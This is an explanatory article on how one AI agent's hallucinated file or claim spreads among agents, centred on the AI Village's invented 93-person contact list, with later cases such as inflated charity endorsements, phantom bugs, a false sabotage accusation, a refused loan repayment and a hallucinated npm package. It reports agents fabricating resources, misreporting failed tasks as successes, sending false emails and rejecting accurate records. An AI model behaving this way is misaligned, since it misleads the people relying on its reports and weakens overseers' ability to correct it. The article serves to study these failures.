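# Hallucinated state in multi-agent systems: how one AI agent's invented object becomes a shared belief

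## What is hallucinated state, and how can agents come to share it?

Hallucinated state is a false belief that an AI agent has about its own working environment, for example that a certain file exists or that a task is done. It matters most in multi-agent systems, where agents read each other's messages, files or results while they work, because all the other agents can end up basing their work on one agent's mistake. The best-documented case is from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies pursue goals together. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and Tekofsky estimates in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that every agent lost more than eight hours to it.

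### Agents and what they can see

An agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that runs in a loop with tools such as a browser, email or a command line that let it act as well as answer. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes one such loop. A server sends the model a prompt. The model replies in a fixed format with one action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a post in the group chat. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot, and sends a new prompt containing the screenshot.

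The model's context is all the text and images it receives for its next output. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's context into the task instructions, the history of earlier actions and results, and the current observations, such as a web page or the output of a tool. The model also has general knowledge from its training, but that knowledge cannot include the contents of a folder that someone created this morning. To find out what is in the folder, the agent must look inside it or rely on a record of an earlier look.

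Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) formalize this point in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. The environment has a true state, s, which the agent cannot observe directly, so the agent works from a belief state, b. At each turn, it forms a plan from its belief and goal, p = Φ(b, g), then turns the plan into an action, a = E(b, p). The environment changes, and the agent receives a partial observation of the result and updates its memory and belief. The true state appears in neither formula. If b contains a spreadsheet that does not exist, the plan will rely on that spreadsheet, and only a later observation can correct the belief.

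Sometimes an agent keeps a false belief even when its observation contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to message several people about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but its click went wrong and the screen still showed the conversation with Mike. The agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike.

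Here, saying that an agent "believes" a claim means only that it states the claim as true or acts in a way that depends on it. The word implies nothing about an inner life.

### False claims about the world and about the workspace

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact without support in its evidence or in the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models, like students in a hard exam, make plausible guesses because the usual training and scoring methods reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty.

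Calling a statement false requires saying what it is false about, so Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, judge each output against a "reference world". The evaluator must specify this world, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. In one of their examples, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The reference world is the official record of the prizes, which lists Jon Fosse as the winner. In another, the reference world is a web page with a payment form. An agent has to click "Submit" and issues a click on a submit button, but the page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". Liu and colleagues distinguish hallucination from planning errors, such as when an agent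 sees the page correctly but presses the wrong button.

Another model may well recognise that the Murakami claim is wrong, because models train on public text that includes the prize records. But a second model, however capable, cannot learn from training whether the shared folder holds a list of suppliers. It has to open the folder or read a listing of it to find out. Until it does, it can only judge whether the claim is plausible, and the claim is plausible because most businesses have a list of suppliers somewhere.

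An agent that has not seen part of its workspace should look at it or say that it cannot tell. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, illustrate the risk with an agent that must locate a configuration file. It may answer correctly from a full directory listing, invent a path from a partial one, and invent a different path when an outdated log contradicts what it can see. They also tested models on 529 questions about recorded sessions at a Linux command line. Where the correct answer was "cannot determine", the best models in the test, GPT-5.5 and o3, gave a definite answer 23 per cent of the time. By contrast, GPT-5.5 got fewer than 1 per cent of the questions about values shown in the terminal output wrong.

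*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how errors spread among agents, makes a related distinction between factuality errors and faithfulness errors. A factuality error, like the Murakami claim, contradicts an external reference for the task, such as the known answer or a verified tool output. A faithfulness error is a claim that the agent's own evidence contradicts or fails to support, in a task that calls for an answer from that evidence. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a faithfulness error, in which an agent was asking a colleague, Sarah, to approve the deletion of some code repositories. When a question came up that its instructions did not cover, the agent answered "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in anything it had read.

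Xie and colleagues say these categories can overlap, and an invented file can fall into both. If an agent asserts that the file exists when nothing in its context suggests so, it makes a faithfulness error. Listing the folder then shows that the claim is also a factuality error. To design a defence, Xie and colleagues use a rougher split, in which factuality concerns the outside world and faithfulness concerns the task's requirements and the project's internal state. Under this split, hallucinated state is mostly a faithfulness error.

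Under the stricter definitions, an agent that repeats another agent's hallucination may not be hallucinating itself, because its evidence includes the messages it receives from other agents. The first agent to mention a non-existent spreadsheet has no source for it, but an agent that reads the message and repeats the claim does. The second agent's statement is faithful to its evidence and still false. Software that only compared each agent's output with that agent's context would flag the first agent and pass the agents that repeated its claim.

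### Messages, memory files and shared artefacts

A claim passes between agents at a handoff, where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. It can travel in a message, a memory file or an artefact, which is something agents make or use in their work, such as a document, a form or an account. Suppose three agents are buying furniture for a small firm. One plans the work, one researches products and one places the orders. The planner posts in the group chat, "The supplier spreadsheet is in the shared folder, please use it for the price requests." The folder is empty. The planner has never opened it, and mentioned a spreadsheet because purchasing projects usually have one.

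A message preserves the sender's name and exact words but leaves out nearly all of the actions and reasoning behind them. An O'Reilly article on memory in multi-agent systems notes that each agent keeps its own context, so the others can't see anything it doesn't explicitly communicate. In the AI Village, according to Binksmith, an agent's prompt contains recent chat messages from the others, but only its own recent actions and thoughts. The researcher in the example can therefore read that there is a spreadsheet but can't tell that the planner never opened the folder, because the message would have looked the same after a careful check.

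Messages also drop out of an agent's context, because its size is limited and long jobs exceed it. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that agents therefore work in separate sessions, and that each new one "begins with no memory of what came before". The usual remedy is a memory file of notes that the agent writes for itself and the software puts back into its context in later sessions. In the Village, the software prompts each agent to write such notes after about 40 actions and then starts a new session. When the notes exceed a maximum length, the agent has to shorten them. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), an account of one day in the Village, describes an agent that tried to cut its notes from about 13,500 characters to about 4,000. It learned that a rewrite had to keep at least 7,500, which still allowed it to drop more than two-fifths of the text.

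At the end of its session the researcher writes, "Supplier spreadsheet: in shared folder." It will read this conclusion in every later session, but the note doesn't mention the planner, so the claim has lost its provenance, the record of where it came from and whom it passed through. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that doubts and reasoning tend to disappear in the same way. Within a session, she writes, agents often catch a mismatch by checking their action logs, but after enough summaries only the conclusion is left. A memory file mainly informs an agent's own later sessions, but it also affects other agents. When the buyer asks the next day where the supplier details are, the researcher answers confidently from its notes without mentioning the planner, so the buyer now has what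 looks like a second source.

The buyer opens the folder and finds nothing. It assumes that somebody deleted or misplaced the spreadsheet, so it creates a new file called "Suppliers" and fills in seven companies from a web search so that work can continue. Anyone who opens the folder after that will find a supplier spreadsheet. An artefact keeps its contents available to every agent with access, even if no agent remembers making it, but it doesn't show why it was made unless its maker writes the reason into it. The planner's sentence is now literally true, although the firm never chose these seven companies. Checking whether the file exists would no longer reveal the error, but checking when it was created would, because the file was created after the message that first mentioned it.

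Artefacts also make a claim harder to correct, because later work builds on them. Xie and colleagues point out that in many systems the intermediate outputs serve as the state of the project. An early error becomes part of the sources, assumptions and evaluation criteria that the next steps take as fixed, so a late correction conflicts with all of them. This happens only if somebody uses the artefact. Kozobarich cites TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world, in which written artefacts made information more stable when other agents read and reworked them, but did little otherwise. The Village's agents write many guides and histories that they never reopen.

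For the same reason, it helps to distinguish repeating a claim from adopting it. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a claim if its output logically entails the claim, or if its conclusion or action would fail without it. An agent that writes "The planner mentioned a spreadsheet" is only repeating the claim, but one that sends the seven companies a price request addressing them as the firm's established suppliers has adopted it, even if the request never mentions the spreadsheet. A false consensus exists when most agents in a system have adopted the same false claim and that condition is stable. Xie and colleagues also describe this state with a formal model of spread.

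### Lies and planted errors

None of the three agents in the example was lying. A speaker lies by saying something they have grounds to think is false, and it is hard to establish that a language model has done this. The best available evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports many convenient falsehoods from 16 models, including invented endorsements in emails to charities, but no case in which a model wrote that it meant to lie and then did. However, in a review of 109,000 summaries of such reasoning, Tekofsky counts 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, or about one in 1,700 summaries. This count includes only intentions that appeared in the written reasoning, so it is a lower limit on deliberate fabrication.

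Deception is easier to identify when experimenters build it into the task. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes a game whose rules required some Village agents to sabotage a shared project in secret. *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, reports on repeated games in which each agent deliberated privately, then announced a move, then made one. If the move differed from the announcement, the private deliberation showed whether the agent had planned the difference.

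Many fabrications fall somewhere between honest invention and lying. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models ordinary office tasks in which something was broken, such as a missing download tool or a document that did not exist. When the file-reading tool did not work, the share of runs in which the agent failed to report the problem ranged from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi-k2. In the download tasks, some agents wrote the missing file themselves, saved it locally and reported success. Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition requires only that the final report imply success where the record of the agent's actions shows failure, whatever the agent intended. Intent makes little difference to the next agent, which finds the fabricated file on the disk under the right name whether its maker meant to mislead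 or was filling a gap. A label in the file saying that the content was synthetic would make a difference, and Guo and colleagues counted agents that disclosed this as honest.

False information can also come from outside, when an attacker plants it in a document or message that the agents will read. Xie and colleagues separate such attacks from errors that arise inside the system through randomness in the model's output, limited context or ordinary hallucination. An attacker chooses the false claim's wording and entry point to do the most damage, whereas an agent's own errors are unplanned. The subject here is errors that arise without an attacker.

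Experiments with planted errors remain relevant because a claim can spread between agents in the same way whatever its origin. Spontaneous hallucinations are too irregular to compare across systems, so even when Xie and colleagues tested accidental errors, they planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions for each run. These experiments measure how far an error spreads once it exists. Estimating how often agents produce errors unaided requires observing systems where none have been planted.

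## What happened with the 93-person contact list?

In June 2025, four agents in the AI Village were organising a public reading of a story they had written when one of them, OpenAI's o3, mentioned a 93-person mailing list that did not exist. Nobody had planted the error. All four agents looked for the list for four days, while people watching repeatedly told them there was no list.

### The Village in spring 2025

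According to the software developer Simon Willison, a US non-profit called Sage built the Village and runs it under the name AI Digest. The experiment began on 2 April 2025 with four agents, whose task was to raise money for charity. By AI Digest's count, they raised $1,984. AI Digest's founder, Adam Binksmith, described the set-up in those months in *The AI Village*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Each agent had a Google account with email and file storage, and its own Linux computer, which it controlled with a mouse and keyboard or by running commands directly. The agents had no money and no way to speak. They ran for two hours every weekday.

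The memory system was simpler than it later became. An agent could add a line to its notes after each chat message or computer session, and when it condensed the notes, it could correct any line it had since found to be false. Staff announced each goal once in the chat and did not repeat it in the prompt. The agents therefore had to keep anything they needed to know for longer than a session in these notes, including the goal itself.

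The agents could not read each other's notes or see each other's screens. They shared information through the group chat, and sometimes by email or in Google documents. Until August 2025, anyone who visited the website could also write in the chat because, as Binksmith explains, the models of that time needed help to make progress. Some visitors gave good advice, and others tried to distract the agents or talk them into misbehaving. Staff messages had no special label, so the agents had to remember which names belonged to the people in charge. One agent, Claude Opus 4, kept a list in its notes of which visitors were helpful and which it should not trust.

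### An invented budget and an invented phone

On 15 May 2025 Binksmith posted a new goal, which the agents had put together partly from viewers' suggestions. The goal, which is also the title of the timeline page by the organisers, AI Digest, was *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. The agents at that point were o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 wrote "Resonance", an interactive science fiction story, in the chat within hours, and Sonnet turned it into slides.

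GPT-4.1 left the Village soon afterwards. Its replacement, o4-mini, said on its first day that the draft was about 4,500 words long, although it had never opened it. Binksmith told o4-mini to stop making things up because doing so would confuse the viewers and the other agents. Claude Opus 4 replaced o4-mini within days.

o3 had the job of finding a venue and began by inventing a budget, which Binksmith puts at $2,000. The agents ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets, comparing wheelchair access and audio-visual equipment, but contacted very few. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, the organisers' recap from July 2025, counts eight emails to venues in 26 days: one from o3, three from Sonnet and four from Opus. One venue replied with a price of $7,500, far more than the invented budget.

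Next, a public library in Oakland did not answer Opus's emails, and Opus concluded that somebody would have to call. Opus recognised that it could not make the call itself, and Sonnet asked the staff to do it. But o3 insisted that it could call, and Binksmith remembers it reporting that it was on the phone with his colleague Zach. A visitor then pointed out that the library took bookings online. The agents still tried to open accounts with several internet phone services in case they had to ring other venues, and Gemini kept trying after the event had a location and no more calls were needed.

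The belief in the phone lasted as long as the project did. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, her account of hosting the event, Schiavo recalls o3 insisting that it had a mobile phone and that its name was Olivia Zhao. The agents had chosen human pseudonyms because a visitor had suggested that venues were treating emails signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" as spam, and the others had started calling o3 Olivia in the chat.

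By this time o3 had also appointed itself "ops lead" and was giving the other agents instructions, which they usually accepted. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile covering the agent's whole stay in the Village, reports that o3 made 192 requests to other agents, who agreed to 96 per cent of them and followed through on 71 per cent.

According to the timeline, Binksmith told the agents on 10 June to stop looking for venues and instead choose a public park, do without a permit and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 picked Dolores Park in San Francisco for an event on 18 June.

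### Four days of searching

With eight days left, the agents needed guests. Sonnet made a sign-up form and started advertising on Twitter. Then o3 brought up a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people, for no reason the organisers could identify. It also falsely claimed to have a personal alumni group on Slack, a workplace chat service.

It told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to make one, and created an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The name made it look as if somebody had exported 93 entries from another system. An agent that opened the file would find it blank, which is also how a damaged or failed export would look.

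All four agents then tried to recover the contents, spending hours searching Google Drive for a CSV file, a plain-text table. During the search, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A SHA-256 hash is a string of 64 characters that a program computes from a file's contents, so an agent that quotes one implies that it has the file. The string looks random, and nobody can tell a real hash from an invented one without the file to test it against. The hashes also didn't stand out in o3's messages, which were usually full of exact timestamps and identifiers.

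The agents were having real trouble with their sign-up form in the same week. They made several versions that the public could not open, and o3 kept posting incomplete links that led to error pages until visitors taught the agents to paste links instead of retyping them. These problems made it reasonable to worry about lost sign-ups, which may explain why the false belief had changed slightly by 13 June. By then, the agents apparently thought the form had collected responses and then lost them.

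Several visitors told the agents repeatedly that the file did not exist and never had, but the search continued. Opus then set out to "rebuild" the list from addresses in its own mailbox, and produced a mailing list of the agents themselves and the Village help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added the contact addresses of three venues. A version by o3 eventually included some San Francisco media outlets. The agents now had lists of real addresses, though hardly anyone on them was a likely guest, and the word "rebuild" preserved the assumption that an original had existed.

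On Friday 13 June Binksmith wrote in the chat that the agents' belief about lost responses was categorically wrong: "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory." At about this point the agents accepted that the list had never existed. It is unclear from AI Village's recap whether this message changed their minds or the visitors had gradually persuaded them.

Three days later, the agents still thought nobody had signed up. Opus opened the sign-up form's record of responses and found eight, which had been coming in all along.

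### The order of events

The organisers' two accounts differ on when o3 invented the list. In the recap, this happens after the agents have settled on the park. In the timeline, the list appears in the entry for Day 63, a week before the Day 70 entry in which Binksmith tells them to choose a park. The Village counts its days from 2 April, according to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, so Day 63 was 3 June and Day 70 was 10 June. The Day 63 entry also quotes Binksmith's correction, timestamped Day 73 (13 June).

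The recap's order is more likely to be right. Days 70 to 73 ran from a Tuesday to a Friday, which matches the four working days the recap gives for the search. If the search had started on 3 June and lasted four days, Binksmith would have been correcting the mistake a week after the agents had dropped it. The timeline's narrative is also the weaker source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it, and it carries a notice that it may contain inaccuracies. AI Digest advises researchers to treat such summaries as secondary because the model writes them without seeing what the agents did on their computers.

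The connection between Binksmith's message and the list is uncertain. Binksmith mentioned lost form responses but not a list or 93 people, so the connection rests on the timeline. According to the recap, staff ended the venue search "by day 20" of the goal. That roughly fits 10 June, the nineteenth weekday, but the twentieth calendar day was 3 June, the date the timeline gives for the list. AI Digest's dates are also not always consistent. Its timeline has o4-mini arriving on 19 May, while its record of arrivals and departures has 22 May. o3 may have first mentioned the list in early June, with the long search coming later. The full chat log, which AI Digest releases to researchers who apply, has a timestamp on every message and would settle the matter.

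### What the search cost

Four days at two hours a day is eight hours for each agent, which fits the figure of more than eight hours in Tekofsky's review of the year. The search therefore lasted about a sixth of the goal's 48 hours of running time. The figure is best read as the length of the episode, since the timeline places the long struggle with the sign-up links in the same four days, and the agents can't have spent every minute on the list.

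The invented budget may have done more damage. Binksmith estimates that the agents spent around 14 days on the venue, much of it on places they had no money to hire. They needed a venue anyway, but they would have had good reason to consider a park sooner if they had known they had nothing to spend.

The event took place on 18 June as planned. Schiavo had offered to host it only the day before, after seeing one of Sonnet's tweets. She read the story aloud while the audience voted on what happened at each branch. The organisers had aimed for 100 people and counted 23. Schiavo, who knew most of the early arrivals, puts the number at 20-odd in one place and about 25 in another. Nobody can say how many more would have come if the agents had spent those four days on publicity.

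The agents paid much less attention to a real file than to the imaginary one. Gemini had made some good illustrations for the story and emailed one to all the other agents. They ignored it, Gemini never followed up, and the organisers found the pictures on its computer after the event. AI Village's recap compares the two cases and acknowledges that the team did not know why one piece of information had entered the agents' shared memory and the other had not. One visible difference is that o3's instruction required Sonnet to do something about the list, which created unfinished work for the others to help with.

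### The organisers' explanation

The organisers' first explanation, in the recap, is that o3 made things up most often of the four agents, and the others tended to take statements at face value and write them into their notes as facts. Binksmith gave the same explanation in the interview, saying that o3 was poisoning the well and that the worst-performing member can drag down a group like this. He thought the inventions came mostly from the model's character, but he was unsure whether they were also building up in o3's notes, since it had been hallucinating more over time. AI Digest removed o3 from the Village in November 2025.

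Tekofsky's later review attributes the spread to a different cause, "sycophantic agreement". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with whoever it is talking to, even when it has reason to disagree. The two explanations overlap, but an agent that simply believes its colleagues will record a false claim even if it isn't sycophantic, because it has no reason to doubt the claim.

What happened next fits the first explanation better. Once visitors began to object, the agents had reason to doubt the list. If they simply tended to agree with whoever was speaking, they should have agreed with the visitors too and dropped it. But they may have done so briefly and then gone back to their notes, or they may have deferred more readily to an agent that called itself ops lead than to strangers in the chat. The published accounts include too little of what the agents wrote at the time to decide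 between these possibilities.

### How far the case can be generalised

Tekofsky calls the events of the Village "existence proofs". They show that a behaviour can occur, though another run with the same models might have gone quite differently. This case is a strong existence proof because four of the leading models of mid-2025 acted for days on a belief in a file that none of them had seen, and kept doing so after people had told them plainly that it was false. No attacker was involved, and nobody was trying to make the claim convincing.

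The episode is much weaker evidence about o3, or about any of the other models. The Village had one copy of each, with one continuous set of notes, so we can't tell a habit of the model from one that this copy picked up along the way. Tekofsky gives the example of Gemini, which recorded a series of supposed software faults in its notes and then expected its next misclick to be a fault too. By June, o3 had been in the Village for about eight weeks and had already claimed a budget, a phone and a position of authority. A copy without that history might never have mentioned a list.

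The open chat makes the episode even harder to interpret. The agents read visitors' messages, and no one controlled what the visitors wrote or when. A proper test would give many new groups of agents the same goal and the same outside messages, then count how many groups came to believe in something that did not exist. AI Digest has tried a few of the Village's goals with a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group. That is a reason to doubt the value of the teamwork, but it doesn't show how often a team will come to share a false belief.

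The case also does not show how often agents come to share a hallucination. It became well known because it was long, funny and easy to retell, and the organisers chose it from a record that now covers more than a year. Shorter episodes, in which one agent named a non-existent file and another wasted ten minutes on it, would rarely make it into a recap. Counting them would require checking the agents' statements in the logs against the screenshots, since agents sometimes misreport what they have done, as AI Digest warns users of its dataset.

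## Has it happened elsewhere, and do newer models still do it?

Agents have come to share false beliefs several times since the search for the contact list, both in the Village and outside it. o3 seems to have made up the list from nothing, but most of the later cases began when one agent misread something real, such as an email or a missed click, and others accepted its interpretation.

### A rejection that became an endorsement

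In autumn 2025 the Village's goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and the four Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. According to AI Village, only one charity, Heifer International, replied. Two of its representatives turned the tool down, one in a message to Opus 4.1 and the other in a message to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

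Opus 4.1 understood Heifer's reply correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the polite refusal showed that Heifer had "read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that this counted as "social proof". Kozobarich reports that the validation then went into memory as an essential part of all future outreach.

The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested how fast it loaded, although o3 had run that test. In another email, Sonnet 4.5 named Heifer's senior director as the tester. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1, which had received a rejection of its own, wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Kozobarich writes that by the end of the campaign, agents were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility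 of more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut manual screening time by 90 per cent.

Over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, some about this tool and some about a puzzle game that the Village made for a later goal. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

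The puzzle game suggests what the other models would have done without Sonnet 4.5's mistake. No agent had supplied a false claim, and most of the first emails were accurate. After five to ten emails each, the Claude agents were making things up again. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game in class, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 added testimonials from players who did not exist. Sonnet 4.5's message explains why all the agents named Heifer, but they would probably have exaggerated something without it. Ignorance doesn't explain Opus 4.1's emails, because its memory file contained both the rejection and the claim of social proof.

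### Bugs that were mostly misclicks

Gemini 2.5 Pro often misses the button it is trying to click and tends to blame the software. During a 2025 competition to sell merchandise, this kept it from listing a product for most of two weeks. Tekofsky reports that its claims about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers.

The fullest account is *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, two regular viewers with no connection to the project. It describes a week-long debugging session in which the agents followed Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead and documented 26 bugs. The bugs in Gemini's reports had technical-sounding names, such as "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization". The Claude agents were usually the steadiest in the group, but they gradually stopped attempting tasks they could do, because they had accepted that the environment did not work.

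This belief is harder to test than a belief that a file exists. When a click has no effect, the screenshot looks the same whether the agent missed the button or the button is faulty, and a list of 26 known faults makes a faulty button seem more likely.

Binksmith eventually told the agents that the problems were mainly their own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this and recorded it in its memory as the "Day 252 Operational Reset" (9 December 2025 by the Village's calendar). During a later chess tournament, it reported "game-breaking bugs" again and withdrew. On one such occasion, Gemini 3 Pro did not take Binksmith's word and asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the faults. When the faults could not be reproduced, Gemini 3 Pro recorded in its memory that it had disproved them itself and did not mention Binksmith.

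Nobody has measured how much work the agents lost. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe their article as far from rigorous, and they chose the episodes that struck them. But Tekofsky's report supports their main point, and it comes from the organisers, who could read all the logs.

### A hidden message in the indentation

In early 2026 the organisers had 12 agents build a computer game together under the sabotage rules mentioned earlier. Every day each agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into the game without the others noticing. The agents could call four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect until the next day.

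GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the other agents suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 examined a script that GPT-5 had written with uneven indentation. Kozobarich explains that DeepSeek assigned the letters E and G to the spacing and treated the resulting string, EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, as a possible hidden signature. Tekofsky reports that every other agent went along with DeepSeek and that GPT-5 was apologetic. GPT-5 lost its place in the project for the day, although it was never a saboteur.

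The string was almost worthless as evidence. If E and G are equally likely at each position, about 90 per cent of random 14-letter strings contain "EGG". An agent could have discovered this by decoding a few scripts by other agents in the same way.

This case is a poor guide to ordinary work because the agents knew from the game's rules that some of their colleagues might be lying. Suspicion was therefore reasonable, and people who play such games also exclude innocent players. Some agents may have voted against GPT-5 because of its silence and paid little attention to the string. The case does show agents producing evidence to fit a suspicion they already had, whereas in the Heifer emails they exaggerated a piece of good news.

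### An impersonation that did not happen

By August 2026 each agent in the Village had its own task. Claude Opus 4.6 traded on Manifold Markets, a prediction-market website with its own currency, mana. It had to repay a mana loan by 7 August. On 6 August it realised that it had hallucinated two Grand Slam titles for Sinner, a tennis player it had bet on, and that it could not easily turn its holdings into mana. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a viewer called floomf2653, uses the Village's timestamped recordings to reconstruct what happened next.

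Just before 2 p.m., somebody really did break into Opus 4.6's account on the site and send most of its mana away. Half an hour later, a user asked Claude Opus 4.5, which ran a newsletter and was in touch with several traders, to tell Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.5 passed the request to the group chat and to a second user. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed message and said the first user should email it directly. Opus 4.5 reported this answer to the first user and to a third, but not to the second, so its conversation with the second user still ended with the request to pay the lender.

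Meanwhile, GLM-5.2, which was responsible for the agents' well-being, was reading the public messages to Opus 4.6. The agents kept a numbered list of suspicious behaviour, where "Pattern 14" meant attempts to manipulate them. At 3:16 p.m. GLM-5.2 classified a repeated request for payment as instance 58 of this pattern. Eight minutes later it warned the other agents of "a coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". At 3:57 Opus 4.6 changed an instruction in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure over the loan. Most of the people who wrote to it over the following hours had money at stake and wanted it to repay the loan, and one sent it 5,000 mana to do so.

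The next morning Opus 4.5 opened its conversation with the second user and found its own message from the day before. The message contradicted the story all the agents now accepted, and Opus 4.5 did not remember sending it, so it concluded that somebody had hacked or impersonated it. GLM-5.2 agreed, and the supposed impersonation became instance 66 of Pattern 14. Three agents included it in a draft article about the affair, and floomf2653's reconstruction is a reply to that draft.

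Unlike the agents that searched for the contact list, Opus 4.5 had a conversation on its own account that accurately recorded what had happened. It rejected this record because it did not fit the shared story. The real break-in a day earlier had made a second one easier to believe.

The lender was not repaid. Shortly after noon on 7 August, Opus 4.6 announced that it would not forward any mana even if somebody gave it the full amount. floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2's warnings caused this by turning repayment from a matter of honesty into a surrender to pressure. The timing fits, since on the morning of 6 August Opus 4.6 was still considering selling at a loss to meet the deadline. But Opus 4.6 also said that the payment would use up its balance and conflict with its goal, a reason unrelated to manipulation, so it might have decided the same way without GLM-5.2.

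### Cases outside the Village

The best-documented case outside the Village involves a software package that did not exist. JavaScript programmers share code through a public registry called npm, and the command "npx" followed by a package's name downloads and runs that package. In January 2026, the security researcher Eriksen reported in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 code repositories referred to a package named "react-codeshift", which nobody had ever published. The name combines those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

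Eriksen traced it to a change made to one repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 model-written "skills", text files that tell an agent how to carry out a task. At least two contained commands to run the package. About 100 of the 237 repositories were copies that kept the file in the same place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

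On 14 January Eriksen registered the name and published an empty package under it. Unused packages usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from programs that scan or copy the registry, and then none. This one had about 74 on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five days. Eriksen concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but people reading the file could also have run the command, and download counts don't show who did.

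The package did no damage, although an attacker who had registered the name first could have run code on those machines. The number 237 overstates the case as evidence about agents, because most of the spread came from copying whole repositories, which doesn't require believing that the package exists. Agents are involved only at the last step, when one follows a command that another model invented. Eriksen's precaution also means that, from 14 January onward, an agent that checks whether react-codeshift exists will find that it does.

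The journalist Evan Ratliff describes a less clear case in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026). In June 2025 he began setting up HurumoAI, a company in which all his colleagues were AI agents with names, job titles and separate memories. He gave the chief executive, "Kyle Law", only a basic role. When Ratliff asked for more details, Kyle replied that he had studied at Stanford and worked at two other start-ups. The answer went into Kyle's memory document, and Kyle repeated it whenever the subject came up.

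The agents also invented work. One phoned Ratliff to report user tests and 200 users, none of them real. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he estimates that the agents made up about 10 per cent of what they told him. He offers less evidence that the agents believed each other. When one mentioned a weekend hike, others praised the trail and described hikes of their own, and they could continue for hours until the account ran out of credit. But Ratliff had asked them to play employees, and agreeing about a hike is part of that role. He gives no example of one agent relying on another's invented work.

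Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company in which five agents with different jobs settled on a false record of an outage at an important customer. The finance agent's note mentioned a problem with "release timing" but left out the decision that had caused it. The engineering agent worked from that note, and the operations agent worked from engineering's. The company's records ended up showing that the clock for compensating the customer had stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough for compensation to be due. All five agents received the decisive evidence in the fifth round, but they wrote five more reports without changing the record.

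A single agent given the same scenario did not make this mistake, which suggests that dividing the work among agents caused it. However, the experimenter had already tried several other scenarios in which the team kept accurate records, and adjusted the set-up until the team failed. The result therefore cannot show how common such failures are.

### Early and late models

Tekofsky's review of 2025 contains the clearest evidence of progress. o3 regularly invented resources, such as a phone and a budget, while GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, had not done so. Agents from the end of the year also tended to be more truthful in general. But OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and AI Village published the review on 2 February 2026, so there had been less than two months to observe GPT-5.2, compared with about seven for o3. AI Village also reported that no other agent shared o3's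 habit of filling gaps with plausible data and then forgetting that the data were fake. Some of the improvement may therefore come from o3's departure.

A model that rarely invents things can still accept what another agent has invented. According to Tekofsky, all of the other agents in the sabotage game went along with the accusation against GPT-5. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 were among the 12 agents in that game. In the loan affair, Opus 4.6 hallucinated two tennis titles on its own and then adopted GLM-5.2's account of a pressure campaign.

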